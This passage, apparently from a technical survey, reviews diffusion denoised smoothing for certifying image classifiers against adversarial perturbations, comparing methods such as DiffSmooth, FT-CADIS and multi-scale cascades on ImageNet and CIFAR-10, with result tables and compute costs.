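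| System | Extra data | Clean accuracy | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | no | 83.8% | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | no | 85.9% | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| Best earlier methods | no | – | 71.0% | 60.4% | 52.4% | 39.8% |
| ViT | yes | 88.1% | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| ViT, fine-tuned | yes | 91.2% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
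| Best earlier method | yes | – | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |

The clean accuracies and the results up to radius 0.75 are for σ = 0.25. Radius 1.0 requires σ = 0.5, where clean accuracy is between 66% and 82%.

Without extra data, the method certifies 56% at radius 0.5 using the unmodified Wide-ResNet. That is well above the 41% of the 2020 white-box pipeline, but below the best specially trained classifiers. The ViT scores seven points higher, but it differs from the Wide-ResNet in size and design as well as in training data, so these results do not show how much of that gain comes from the extra photographs. As on ImageNet, competing methods do better at larger radii.

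Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that a plain ResNet-110 with the diffusion model in front of it had a certified accuracy of 46% at radius 0.5 and 25% at radius 1.0, compared with 43% and 23% for the same network trained on noise. In 2020, the denoiser had trailed noise training by a few points in this comparison on CIFAR-10.

Fine-tuning helped the Wide-ResNet far more than the ViT, with a gain of eight points at radius 0.5 and ten at 1.0. This suggests that denoised images differ noticeably from the clean ones the Wide-ResNet was trained on, even when a person can easily recognise them. Carlini and colleagues likewise explain the ViT's advantage by its ability to cope better with this shift. Fine-tuning takes very little computing compared with training the diffusion model, but it gives up the advantage of leaving the classifier unchanged. Later work, including *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised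 Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, focused mainly on correcting the denoiser's errors.

### Why training on many noise levels helps

In one-shot denoising, the diffusion model does the same job as a custom denoiser, at one noise level and in one pass, so it is not obvious why it should do better. To test whether the range of noise used in training could help explain this, Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10, with ranges from a single noise level to the full range of an ordinary diffusion model. They then measured how often the off-the-shelf ViT correctly labeled images after noising and one-shot denoising.

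| Noise in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 79.0% | 16.2% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 only | 14.5% | 60.1% | 15.4% |
| 1.0 only | 13.9% | 13.5% | 35.5% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| 0 to 0.25 | 84.5% | 14.5% | 9.9% |
| 0 to 1.0 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| Full range | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

Training the denoiser only at σ = 0.5 gives an accuracy of 60.1% at that level. Adding the two other levels raises it to 68.1%, and training on the full range raises it to 72.3%, even though only a small share of that training is near σ = 0.5. A denoiser trained at a single level gives accuracies close to random guessing (10%) at any other level.

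Lee had found the same effect a year earlier by comparing one score network trained at many noise levels with separate networks for σ = 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Lee suggested that strong noise produces training examples in the regions between natural images, where a network otherwise has few examples to learn from. Another possible reason is that a network can learn fine texture under weak noise and has to rely on overall shape under strong noise, and denoising an image at σ = 0.5 requires some of both. Neither study tested these explanations.

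The benefit has a limit, since at σ = 1.0 the noise range from 0 to 1.0 did slightly better than the full range. The experiment also used only diffusion models, so it doesn't show whether model size matters. A DnCNN trained at many noise levels might have closed part of the gap with a fraction of the compute, but neither Lee nor Carlini and colleagues report trying one.

### One pass or many steps

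A diffusion model generates a picture over hundreds or thousands of steps. At each step t, it estimates the clean image, blends that estimate with the current noisy image, and adds a little fresh noise to get the image for step t − 1. This process gives sharper pictures than a single pass does, and one might expect it to give the classifier better images too.

Carlini and colleagues found that, at σ = 1.0, standard classifiers were more accurate on images denoised in one pass than on images from the full diffusion process. One pass returned blurry images that mostly remained faithful to the original. The full process returned sharp, realistic images, but their details often did not match the original, and some showed something else altogether.

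Their explanation is that the first pass already has all the available information about the original, and every later step mixes in new noise, which can only destroy some of it. The random steps also fill in by chance whatever the noisy copy leaves undetermined. Suppose a noisy copy is equally consistent with many pictures, 60% of them of cats and 40% of dogs. The full process picks one of these pictures more or less at random, so in about 40% of runs it produces a convincing dog, and the classifier votes "dog". One pass returns something close to the average of all the possible originals. A theorem by Zhang, Chen and colleagues confirms this for a well-trained model. If that average looks slightly more like a cat, the classifier can vote "cat" every time.

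Many denoising steps can still help if they are not random. Carlini and colleagues also tried the deterministic EDM sampler, which adds no fresh noise. It used 18 steps and 35 network evaluations per CIFAR-10 image. The table gives the share of images that the unmodified classifiers labelled correctly after denoising.

| Classifier and denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, one pass | 81.3% | 64.0% | 35.8% |
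| Wide-ResNet, EDM sampler | 85.0% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
| ViT, one pass | 84.9% | 71.6% | 50.8% |
| ViT, EDM sampler | 86.1% | 73.1% | 54.0% |

Loss of information cannot be the full explanation. The classifiers do better with the sampler's output, even though that output depends only on the noisy image and so cannot contain more information about the original. The most likely reason is that the sampler returns sharper images, closer to those the classifiers were trained on, without inventing details at random. The gains fit this explanation. At σ = 1.0, the Wide-ResNet, which had also gained most from fine-tuning on denoised images, improved by 18 points, while the ViT improved by only three.

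Carlini and colleagues did not report certified accuracy with this sampler. One practical obstacle is that it needs 35 evaluations per vote, which makes the slowest part of the pipeline 35 times slower.

### What "for free" leaves out

The "for free" in the title means that the user trains nothing, which is accurate for ordinary photographs. A custom denoiser for a ResNet-50, by comparison, took about 204 GPU-hours to train per noise level. Training the diffusion model took far more computing. Dhariwal and Nichol estimated 916 days on one V100 card for a version that also receives the image's class, about 100 times as long as a custom denoiser took on the same type of card. OpenAI, where the two worked, paid for the training and published the networks. Someone who needs to protect an X-ray classifier may find no suitable diffusion model to download, and would then have to train one or go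 back to a smaller denoiser.

Running the pipeline takes a lot of compute. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy copies a second on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. At that speed, one certificate with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes, and certifying the 10,000 test images takes 14 days. Certifying them at all three of the noise levels they used would take six weeks on one card for each classifier.

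For ImageNet, they report that denoising and classifying takes 1.5 seconds per image, with 32 images in a batch. This is almost certainly the time for a whole batch, so a certificate with 10,000 noisy copies would take about eight minutes. If each copy took 1.5 seconds, the certificate would take more than four hours. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured 553 seconds for denoising 10,000 copies on an A6000, a workstation card, which fits the whole-batch reading.

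In their measurements, denoising took 553 seconds, and the ResNet-50 then classified all the copies in 11 seconds. A ResNet-50 trained on noise would need only the 11 seconds and, as the comparison above showed, would certify about as many photographs at radius 0.5. An owner who can retrain a classifier can either train it once for each noise level or accept votes that are about 50 times slower for as long as the system is in use. Everyday prediction with 100 copies takes about five seconds per photograph with the BEiT pipeline, if the 1.5 seconds are for a batch.

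Running the larger denoiser for nine minutes on a rented graphics card adds less than a dollar to the $10 to $15 that a customer of a commercial service pays to classify the 10,000 copies. The customer also doesn't need to train anything or get the provider's cooperation. Customers who can't retrain the classifier therefore have the most to gain from a ready-made diffusion model, although Carlini and colleagues, unlike Salman and colleagues, did not test their method on commercial services.

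*Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) applied the approach to segmentation, in which a network labels each pixel rather than the whole image. It reported an average accuracy gain of 21 percentage points over earlier certified methods.

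## 2023 to 2026: correcting the errors the denoiser leaves

Even a very good denoiser returns an image that differs from the original, and an off-the-shelf classifier was not trained on such images. Researchers have tried to correct the resulting mistakes by changing the vote, training the classifier on denoised images, and adapting the denoiser. On ImageNet, these methods raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 54% to about 63%. Most of them retrain the classifier, which Salman and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

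### The error in a cleaned image

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues derived a formula for the error in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. Substituting the diffusion model's input, x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε, into the one-shot estimate gives the cleaned image, where ε̂ is the model's estimate of the noise:

x̂ = x + √((1 − α_t)/α_t) · (ε − ε̂) = x + σ(ε − ε̂)

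Since σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t, the cleaned image equals the original plus σ times the true noise minus the estimate, or σ × (true noise − estimated noise). In the one-pixel example from the previous section, σ was 0.5 on the model's scale, the true noise was 0.6 standard deviations and the estimate was 0.5. The error was therefore 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the pixel came out as 0.45 instead of 0.40.

Hedayatnia and colleagues call the result covariate shift, the usual term for a model's inputs being distributed differently from its training data. To measure it, they added noise to 3,000 random CIFAR-10 images, denoised each one in a single pass, and computed its distance from the original using the ℓ2 norm and LPIPS, which measures visual similarity using a neural network's internal responses. Both distances grew with the noise level. The denoised images were much closer to the originals than the noisy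 ones were, but a large error remained under strong noise.

A large distance doesn't prove that the classifier makes more mistakes. Fine-tuning the classifier on cleaned images, as Carlini and colleagues had done, gives better evidence. When Hedayatnia and colleagues repeated this with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy at σ = 1.0 rose from 39% to 62%. The denoiser was the same in both cases, so the unmodified network must have been misclassifying many images that still contained enough information to classify.

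Fine-tuning cannot fix every error. A classifier can learn to recognise objects that the denoiser has only blurred. But the denoiser sometimes replaces an object with something else, and if a dog now looks like a cat, no classifier can reliably recover the right label.

### Changing the vote

In *DensePure*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) denoise each noisy copy several times, running the full multi-step diffusion process with different random numbers each time. They classify each result and count the majority label as that copy's single vote. One run may add the wrong details, but different runs tend to add different ones. In the earlier example, where 60% of runs produce a cat and 40% a dog, the majority of 11 runs is "cat" 75% of the time. The certificate remains valid because the base classifier is allowed to use random numbers.

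Zhang, Chen and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on DensePure, wrote that DensePure performs much better than one-shot denoising but takes too much computation to be practical. They had measured 553 seconds for a single denoising pass over 10,000 copies, so ten runs of ten steps each would take about 15 hours. A customer of a commercial service would also pay for ten times as many classifications, raising the price of one certificate from $10–15 to $100–150.

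Their own method, DiffSmooth, repeats the classification instead, which is much faster than the denoising. One vote goes as follows:

1. Add noise at level σ to the image and clean it in one pass.
2. Make m copies of the cleaned image and add fresh noise to each, at a level σ′ no higher than σ. Most of the experiments used m = 21.
3. Run all m copies through a classifier trained on noise of level σ′, and average its probabilities.
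4. Give the vote to the class with the highest average.

The certified radius depends only on the noise in step 1. The second round of noise comes after the denoiser, so it is part of the base classifier.

The pipeline adds weak noise to the cleaned image because the classifier in step 3 was trained on noisy images and does badly on smooth ones. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave cleaned ImageNet photographs directly to noise-trained ResNet-50s, the best certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 30%. With the second round of noise, it was 48%. The weak noise probably also hides some of the small differences between the cleaned image and the original.

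The second round of noise helps only after denoising. Without the denoiser, the two rounds add up to more noise than the classifier was trained on, which reduced the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 57% to 2% at σ = 0.5.

DiffSmooth adds only moderately to the running time. With a ResNet-50, certifying one photograph took 564 seconds for m = 1 and 776 seconds for m = 21, and the increase would be greater with a larger classifier. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested DiffSmooth with 2,000 noisy copies and m = 5, which requires 10,000 classifications, as ordinary diffusion denoised smoothing does, but only a fifth of the denoising. With BEiT as the classifier, this setting certified 76% of photographs at radius 0.5 and 60% at radius 1.0, compared with 71% and 54% for the ordinary method.

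The lower-compute setting does worse at larger radii. With 2,000 votes and σ = 0.5, the certified radius cannot exceed 1.35, so certifying a radius of 1.5 requires stronger noise. At that radius, the lower-compute setting had a certified accuracy of 40%, compared with 53% for the full setting.

DiffSmooth suits an owner who already has a noise-trained classifier, since nothing else needs training. Anyone else has to train one first.

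### Choosing which cleaned images to learn from

Carlini and colleagues had fine-tuned their classifiers on every cleaned image. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, objected that some of those images no longer show the labelled object. If the denoiser has turned a dog into a cat, training on the result with the label "dog" teaches the classifier something false. Their method, FT-CADIS, tries to leave such images out:

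1. Make M noisy copies of a training image and clean each one. M was 4 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for ImageNet.
2. Classify the cleaned copies. Keep those that receive the right label and treat the others as hallucinated.
3. Train the classifier on the copies that remain. If there are none, use the copy with the highest score for the right class.
4. If all M copies received the right label, search around each for a small change that moves the classifier's probabilities furthest from their average over the M copies. Train on the worst case found.

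The selection in step 2 is repeated throughout training because the classifier gradually learns to recognise images it got wrong at first. The total loss is the loss from step 3 plus λ times the loss from step 4. A higher λ improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0.5 to 8 increased certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 23% to 29% and reduced clean accuracy from 76% to 69%.

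The selection rule is crude because a wrong label may mean that the denoiser changed the object or only that the image is hard to classify. Jang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.0.

| Fine-tuning method | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cleaned images, no search for worst cases | 54.4% | 39.3% | 28.1% |
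| FT-CADIS without the selection in step 3 | 52.4% | 40.4% | 31.2% |
| FT-CADIS without the condition in step 4 | 11.2% | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| Full FT-CADIS | 48.1% | 40.6% | 32.5% |

Jang and colleagues present the selection in step 3 as a way to prevent a loss of accuracy, but here it lowered clean accuracy by four percentage points and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by one point. The condition in step 4 matters far more. Without it, the classifier also trained on worst cases built from hallucinated images, and its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing.

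For ImageNet, Jang and colleagues used a vision transformer with 87 million weights, less than a third as many as BEiT large. They froze all but its final layer and used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to existing layers, so they trained only 0.9 million weights. The pipeline certified 60% of photographs at radius 1.0 and 39% at radius 2.0, compared with 54% and 30% for the unmodified BEiT.

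The method also helps a much smaller network, ResNet-110. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 31% to 38%, while its clean accuracy again fell, from 75% to 69%.

### Training on the most misleading noise

FT-CADIS discards cleaned images that the classifier gets wrong, but Hedayatnia and colleagues deliberately look for them. They argue that random noise rarely produces the worst errors, so a classifier fine-tuned on random noise remains weak on the difficult cases. Their training objective is

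min over φ of E [ max over ε of −log F_φ(x̂(ε))_y ]

Here φ stands for the classifier's weights, x̂(ε) is the image after adding noise ε and denoising, and F_φ(·)_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label y. Finding the worst possible noise is too difficult, so they approximate it:

1. Draw random noise, add it to a training image and denoise the result.
2. Compute the classifier's loss, and backpropagate it through the classifier and the diffusion model to the noise.
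3. Move every noise value a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Denoise the image again with the altered noise, and train the classifier on the result with the true label.

The noise values have a standard deviation of 1, and the step was 0.05 for ImageNet and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, the alteration is therefore about 5% as long as the noise. The diffusion model's weights do not change, but each training image takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the model, roughly three times the work of ordinary fine-tuning on cleaned images.

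On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues used BEiT-v2 base, a classifier with 87 million weights. Without fine-tuning, the pipeline certified 54% of photographs at radius 1.0. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 59% and their method to 64%. At radius 3.0, the three figures were 13%, 22% and 29%. They tested only 100 photographs, so their method's five-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning at radius 1.0 is a difference of five photographs. The CIFAR-10 results are somewhat more reliable because they come from 500 images. With a ResNet-110, certified accuracy at radius 0.75 was 31% without fine-tuning, 49% with ordinary fine-tuning and 55% with their method.

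These gains seem to contradict the collapse that Jang and colleagues saw when they trained on the worst cases without filtering. The difference is probably due to step size. Hedayatnia and colleagues took a single small step, and they warn that it must not change the image's content much. Larger steps badly distorted the pictures. Both groups trained on difficult images while trying to keep the labelled object recognisable. Jang and colleagues did this by filtering the images, and Hedayatnia and colleagues by limiting the change to the noise.

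### Adapting a denoiser without the original data

The methods so far use a diffusion model trained on the same kind of image as the classifier, and the fine-tuning also requires labelled training images. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where the classifier's owner has the names of its classes but no images. It uses DeepFloyd-IF, a published model that generates images from text.

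Many text-to-image models, including Stable Diffusion, work on a compressed version of the image and cannot directly remove noise from pixels. DeepFloyd-IF works on pixels, generating a small image and then enlarging it with a second diffusion model. Choi and colleagues used the enlarging model as the denoiser because they expected it to preserve what is already in an image instead of adding new content.

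The enlarging model takes two inputs, a noisy large image and an enlarged copy of the small picture with some noise added. Choi and colleagues supplied the same noisy photograph for both, so the denoiser never receives the original and the certificate remains valid. They also multiplied the second input's time step by 1.8, which labels it as noisier than it really is. They explain that an enlarged picture normally lacks fine detail, and that the false setting makes the model rely less on the detail in the photograph. At σ = 0.5, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 16% to 29% with CLIP, a classifier that labels an image by comparing it with written class names.

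They then adapted the pipeline to the task in three steps:

1. Generate one picture for each class from its name.
2. Fine-tune the denoiser on these pictures, with an additional loss that penalises cleaned pictures the classifier gets wrong.
3. Freeze the denoiser and fine-tune the classifier on cleaned versions of the same pictures.

With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adaptation raised the share of photographs the pipeline certified from 47% to 50% at radius 0.5 and from 27% to 34% at radius 1.0. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet gave 49% at radius 0.5 and 33% at radius 1.0 with the same classifier. A classifier's owner who has no ImageNet photographs can therefore do about as well as one who has a denoiser trained on them.

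On four A100 cards, adapting the denoiser took 20 minutes, and adapting the CLIP classifier took another 30. Generating the pictures took longer, at about two minutes each, or 33 hours for 1,000 pictures on one card. One adaptation covers all noise levels, which is not the case for the fine-tuning methods above.

The method does much worse on images that are rare on the web. Using CLIP at radius 0.5, Choi and colleagues certified 11% of satellite photographs, 6% of pictures of skin lesions and 4% of pictures of diseased crops. The denoiser explains only part of these poor results, because CLIP labels only 21% to 43% of the images correctly on these tasks even without an attack. Still, the results suggest the method would not help much at a hospital with an X-ray classifier and few images of its own.

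### The results side by side

The table compares the methods at the same radii. "Extra data" means the classifier learned from images outside the dataset's training set. Each entry comes from the noise level that did best at that radius.

| Method and classifier | Extra data | Noisy copies | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet** | | | | | | | |
| No correction, ResNet-50 | no | 10,000 | 500 | 49.0% | 33.0% | 22.2% | 17.4% |
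| No correction, BEiT large | yes | 10,000 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| DiffSmooth, ResNet-50 | no | 10,000 | 500 | 59.2% | 48.2% | 39.6% | 31.0% |
| DiffSmooth, BEiT large | yes | 10,000 | 500 | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% |
| FT-CADIS, vision transformer | yes | 10,000 | 1,000 | 71.9% | 60.1% | 46.4% | 39.4% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, BEiT-v2 base | yes | 10,000 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |
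| Choi and colleagues, ResNet-50 | denoiser only | 10,000 | about 500 | 50.4% | 34.0% | – | – |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | | |
| No correction, ResNet-110 | no | 100,000 | 500 | 45.8% | 25.0% | 11.0% | 4.2% |
| No correction, vision transformer | yes | 100,000 | 10,000 | 63.0% | 32.1% | – | – |
| DiffSmooth, ResNet-110 | no | 100,000 | 500 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| DiffSmooth, ResNet-110 | yes | 100,000 | 500 | 65.6% | 43.6% | 31.4% | 21.6% |
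| FT-CADIS, vision transformer | yes | 100,000 | 10,000 | 68.4% | 39.9% | 24.2% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, ResNet-110 | no | 10,000 | 500 | 62.8% | 46.6% | 36.0% | 27.2% |

The ResNets in the DiffSmooth rows were trained on adversarial examples as well as noise, which helps at every radius shown.

On ImageNet, the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 77%, from DiffSmooth with BEiT. Hedayatnia and colleagues describe their results as the best at all radii, but on ImageNet they compared their method only with the two versions from Carlini and colleagues. At radii 1.0 and 1.5, the method of Hedayatnia and colleagues scores slightly higher than DiffSmooth, but the difference is smaller than the standard error of about five percentage points for a sample of 100 photographs. At radius 2.0, the three strongest methods are practically tied.

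On CIFAR-10, FT-CADIS leads at radius 0.5 with 68%. Hedayatnia and colleagues lead from radius 1.0 upwards, even though they used a small network, no extra data and a tenth as many noisy copies. These are the best results in the table for pipelines with one fixed noise level. Methods that vary the noise are a separate line of work.

All of these pipelines still need thousands of votes per certificate. In 2026, Lin and colleagues replaced much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network, and reported certification nearly ten times faster than ordinary randomized smoothing. *LipNeXt* (2026) instead uses networks designed to limit how fast their output can change. It criticises randomized smoothing for being slow and for allowing a small chance of a false certificate, which it considers unsuitable for security-critical uses even when that chance is below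 0.1%.

The objection about speed is the stronger of the two. It takes only twice as many noisy copies to reduce the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million while keeping the same radius for a unanimous vote.

### What is left of the original aim

Denoised smoothing originally aimed to leave the classifier unchanged, but FT-CADIS and the method of Hedayatnia and colleagues both fine-tune it, and DiffSmooth needs a classifier already trained on noisy images. Each fine-tuned classifier is also specific to one noise level, so three levels require three versions. The owner must repeat the fine-tuning whenever the original classifier is updated.

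The usual reply is that light fine-tuning takes far less compute than training from scratch. On ImageNet, Jang and colleagues needed 8.4 GPU-days per noise level with LoRA and 11.2 when they trained all the weights, and the average certified radius was nearly the same. Jeong and Shin had needed 32 GPU-days to fine-tune the diffusion model instead.

Whether spending 8.4 GPU-days saves much computation depends on the classifier. The vision transformer was first trained on two billion image-caption pairs, and few owners could repeat that training with noise added. The owner of a ResNet-50 saves little, because 8.4 GPU-days (about 200 GPU-hours) is almost the same as training a custom denoiser took in 2020, and about 70% of what Cohen and colleagues needed to train a ResNet-50 on noise, on older hardware.

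LoRA also leaves most of the original weights unchanged. The owner can store the added matrices and the new final layer separately, and keep using the original classifier for ordinary requests. The certified pipeline needs its own validation even without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning adds little validation work.

The denoiser still improves a classifier that has been retrained on noise, particularly at larger radii, but the classifier's owner has to run a diffusion model on every vote. The clearest evidence comes from the BEiT that Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained on noise. Adding the denoiser and the second round of noise raised its certified accuracy from 70% to 77% at radius 0.5 and from 52% to 63% at radius 1.0.

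Customers with only black-box access gain little from this work because they cannot fine-tune the classifier. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not apply to black-box services. These customers can use DensePure if they can pay for the extra queries. They can also use the text-to-image denoiser without adaptation, but it did slightly worse than an ImageNet diffusion model at radius 0.5 and six points worse at radius 1.0. For ordinary photographs, the uncorrected diffusion denoiser therefore remains their most practical option.

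## 2022 to 2026: varying the noise and discarding votes without losing the proof

Fixed-noise pipelines add equally strong noise to every image and count the classifier's vote on every noisy copy. Researchers have tried to improve on this by fitting the noise level to each image or by discarding low-confidence votes. Both changes can produce false certificates, because an attacker who alters the image can then influence the noise level or which votes count, and the ordinary proof treats these as fixed. Valid versions of both methods exist, but varying the noise helps mainly at large radii, and a single well-chosen noise level often does better at smaller ones.

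### The price of one noise level

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured the trade-off between clean accuracy and certified radius for diffusion denoised smoothing with BEiT on ImageNet. At σ = 0.5, clean accuracy was 74%, but the pipeline certified no photographs at a radius of 2.0. Raising σ to 1.0 increased the share certified at that radius to 24% but lowered clean accuracy to 56%.

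The best noise level differs from image to image. Suppose all 10,000 votes on a photograph of a ship are for "ship" at σ = 0.25. The sample count limits the certified radius to 0.80. If "ship" still gets 97.7% of the votes at σ = 1.0, the radius would rise to about 2.0. On a harder photograph, the right label might get 95% of the votes at σ = 0.25, for a radius of 0.41, but no label might have a majority at σ = 1.0. Jeong and Shin measured how much noise could be added to each CIFAR-10 training image before the right label lost its majority. Ships tolerated much more noise than most other classes, possibly because the sea in the background makes them easier to identify.

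Jeong and Shin also objected to the usual practice of reporting the best noise level for each radius, because getting those results from a real classifier would require knowing in advance which level suits each image.

### How an attacker gets at the noise

The obvious remedy is to set the noise level for each image with a function σ(x). But the attacker submits x + δ, and σ(x + δ) may differ from σ(x).

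The ordinary proof compares two Gaussian noise distributions of equal spread, so its worst-case region has a flat boundary. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) shows that when the spreads differ, the worst-case region for the rival label is a ball if the attacked image gets weaker noise than the original, and everything outside a ball if it gets stronger noise.

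In high dimensions, varying σ with the input ruins the certificate, because the norm of Gaussian noise hardly changes from one draw to the next. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 27.7 at σ = 0.5, give or take 0.35, and about 24.9 at σ = 0.45. The noisy copies of an image at these two levels therefore lie in thin shells that barely overlap. A base classifier could label the outer shell "cat" and the inner one "dog". An attacker who can make σ(x) switch from 0.5 to 0.45 could then change the label with an arbitrarily small δ. Real networks are unlikely to behave like this, but the proof uses only the vote shares, so it has to allow for the possibility.

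Súkeník and colleagues calculated how similar the noise levels of nearby images must be. If a CIFAR-10 image gets 99.9% of the votes at a fixed σ of 0.5, its radius is 1.55. If σ depends on the image, even a radius of 1.0 requires every image within that distance to have a σ of at least 0.477, which is 95.3% of 0.5. For a 256 × 256 pixel photograph, the threshold is 99.4%. These are minimums, and the levels usually have to be even closer.

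They concluded that earlier methods with image-dependent noise had no valid guarantee. Their own version is valid because the noise level σ(x) changes very slowly with the image x, but this leaves little room to adapt the noise, and they wrote that the design still needed improvement. Other groups kept the noise constant within regions that the system stores as it processes test images. Sun and colleagues object that each result then depends on the images processed before it, and that the system cannot process images in parallel.

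### Multi-scale smoothing

Jeong and Shin avoided the function σ(x) altogether. Their cascade runs ordinary denoised smoothing at several fixed noise levels, starting with the strongest:

1. Take the vote at σ = 1.0.
2. If one label has more than half of the votes, return that label and stop.
3. Otherwise, repeat with σ = 0.5 and then with σ = 0.25.
4. If no label has a majority at any level, abstain.

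The noise at each level is the same for every image, so the smoothing theorem limits how far an attack can move each vote share. An attacker can change the cascade's answer by breaking the majority at the level where it stopped, or by creating a majority for another label at a stronger level, so that the cascade stops too early. The certified radius is the smaller of the distances at which these become possible:

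R = min( σ_k Φ⁻¹(p), σ_j Φ⁻¹(1 − q_j) for every stronger level j )

Here σ_k is the level at which the cascade stopped, p is a lower bound on the winning label's share at that level, and q_j is an upper bound on the share of any other label at the stronger level σ_j.

Suppose no class has a majority at σ = 1.0, where "dog" has at most 40% of the votes, and "cat" then wins at σ = 0.5 with at least 90%. The vote at σ = 0.5 alone would certify a radius of 0.64. But an attack of norm 0.25 might give "dog" a majority at σ = 1.0, so the certified radius is 0.25. If "dog" had at most 20% of the votes at σ = 1.0, the certified radius would be 0.64.

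The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet with a vision transformer of 87 million weights. Fine-tuning here means further training of the diffusion model.

| System | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 only | 78.8% | 61.4% | – | – | – |
| σ = 0.5 only | 65.8% | 52.2% | 38.6% | 23.6% | – |
| σ = 1.0 only | 30.6% | 25.8% | 20.6% | 17.0% | 12.6% |
| Cascade of all three | 69.0% | 42.4% | 26.6% | 19.0% | 14.6% |
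| Cascade with fine-tuning | 72.5% | 44.0% | 27.5% | 19.9% | 14.1% |

Compared with σ = 1.0 alone, the full method raises clean accuracy from 30.6% to 72.5% and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.1%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the cascade, and fine-tuning slightly lowers certified accuracy at radius 2.0. The 30.6% baseline was unusually weak, since Carlini and colleagues had reached 60% clean accuracy at σ = 1.0 with BEiT. When Sun and colleagues ran the method on ImageNet with noise levels of 0.5 and 1.0, clean accuracy rose from 56% to 75%.

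At the middle radii, the cascade certifies fewer photographs than a single weaker noise level does. At radius 1.0 it certifies 27.5%, while σ = 0.5 alone certifies 38.6%. The cascade stops at the strongest noise that leaves any label with a majority, however slim. An image with 55% of the votes at σ = 1.0 gets a radius of 0.13, even if 99% of the votes at σ = 0.25 would have given it 0.58.

On CIFAR-10, the cascade took about 1.5 times as long per image, on average, as using a single noise level. An image that goes through all three levels takes three times as long.

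### Fine-tuning the denoiser to fail less confidently

A wrong majority does more harm in a cascade than in an ordinary vote, because it stops the process before it tries the weaker noise. On CIFAR-10, Jeong and Shin found that with σ = 1.0 alone, the system failed on 43.8% of images because no label had a majority, and on 7.6% because a wrong label had one. The cascade cut the first figure to 5.0% but raised the second to 14.5%.

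They therefore fine-tuned the diffusion model so that its mistakes would vary from one noisy copy to the next. They added two losses to the usual denoising objective:

- The Brier loss is the squared difference between the classifier's probabilities for a denoised copy and the right answer. It applies when the classifier is right or unsure.
- The anti-consistency loss compares two noisy copies of one image. If both receive the same wrong label after denoising, the loss pushes one of them away from that label and leaves the other alone.

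On CIFAR-10, adding the anti-consistency loss to the Brier loss reduced the average certified radius. It raised the cascade's clean accuracy from 77.6% to 79.6% but lowered its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 26.8% to 25.0%.

Fine-tuning the diffusion model worked as well as fine-tuning the classifier. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, fine-tuning either one raised the average certified radius from 0.639 to 0.664, and fine-tuning both raised it to 0.673. Unlike a fine-tuned classifier, one fine-tuned diffusion model also covers all three noise levels. Jeong and Shin wrote that their approach extends to black-box classifiers, but both losses need gradients through the classifier, so anyone using a black-box classifier would still need a surrogate.

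The cascade also works better when its noise levels share a denoiser and classifier. With classifiers trained separately for each noise level, clean accuracy was 71%, compared with 81% for the pipeline with an unmodified diffusion model. The researchers think this is because separately trained networks disagree more often about the same image.

### Certifying the choice of noise

Sun and colleagues returned to the idea of a function σ(x), but required a certificate for its output. Suppose σ(x) is certified to give the same noise level for every image within a distance R_σ of the submitted one, and ordinary smoothing at that level certifies the label within R_c. Then the label cannot change within the smaller of the two distances, because every image that close gets the same noise and the ordinary theorem applies. This holds however much σ(x) varies elsewhere. The thresholds that Súkeník and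 colleagues calculated don't apply here, because they concern pairs of images with different noise levels.

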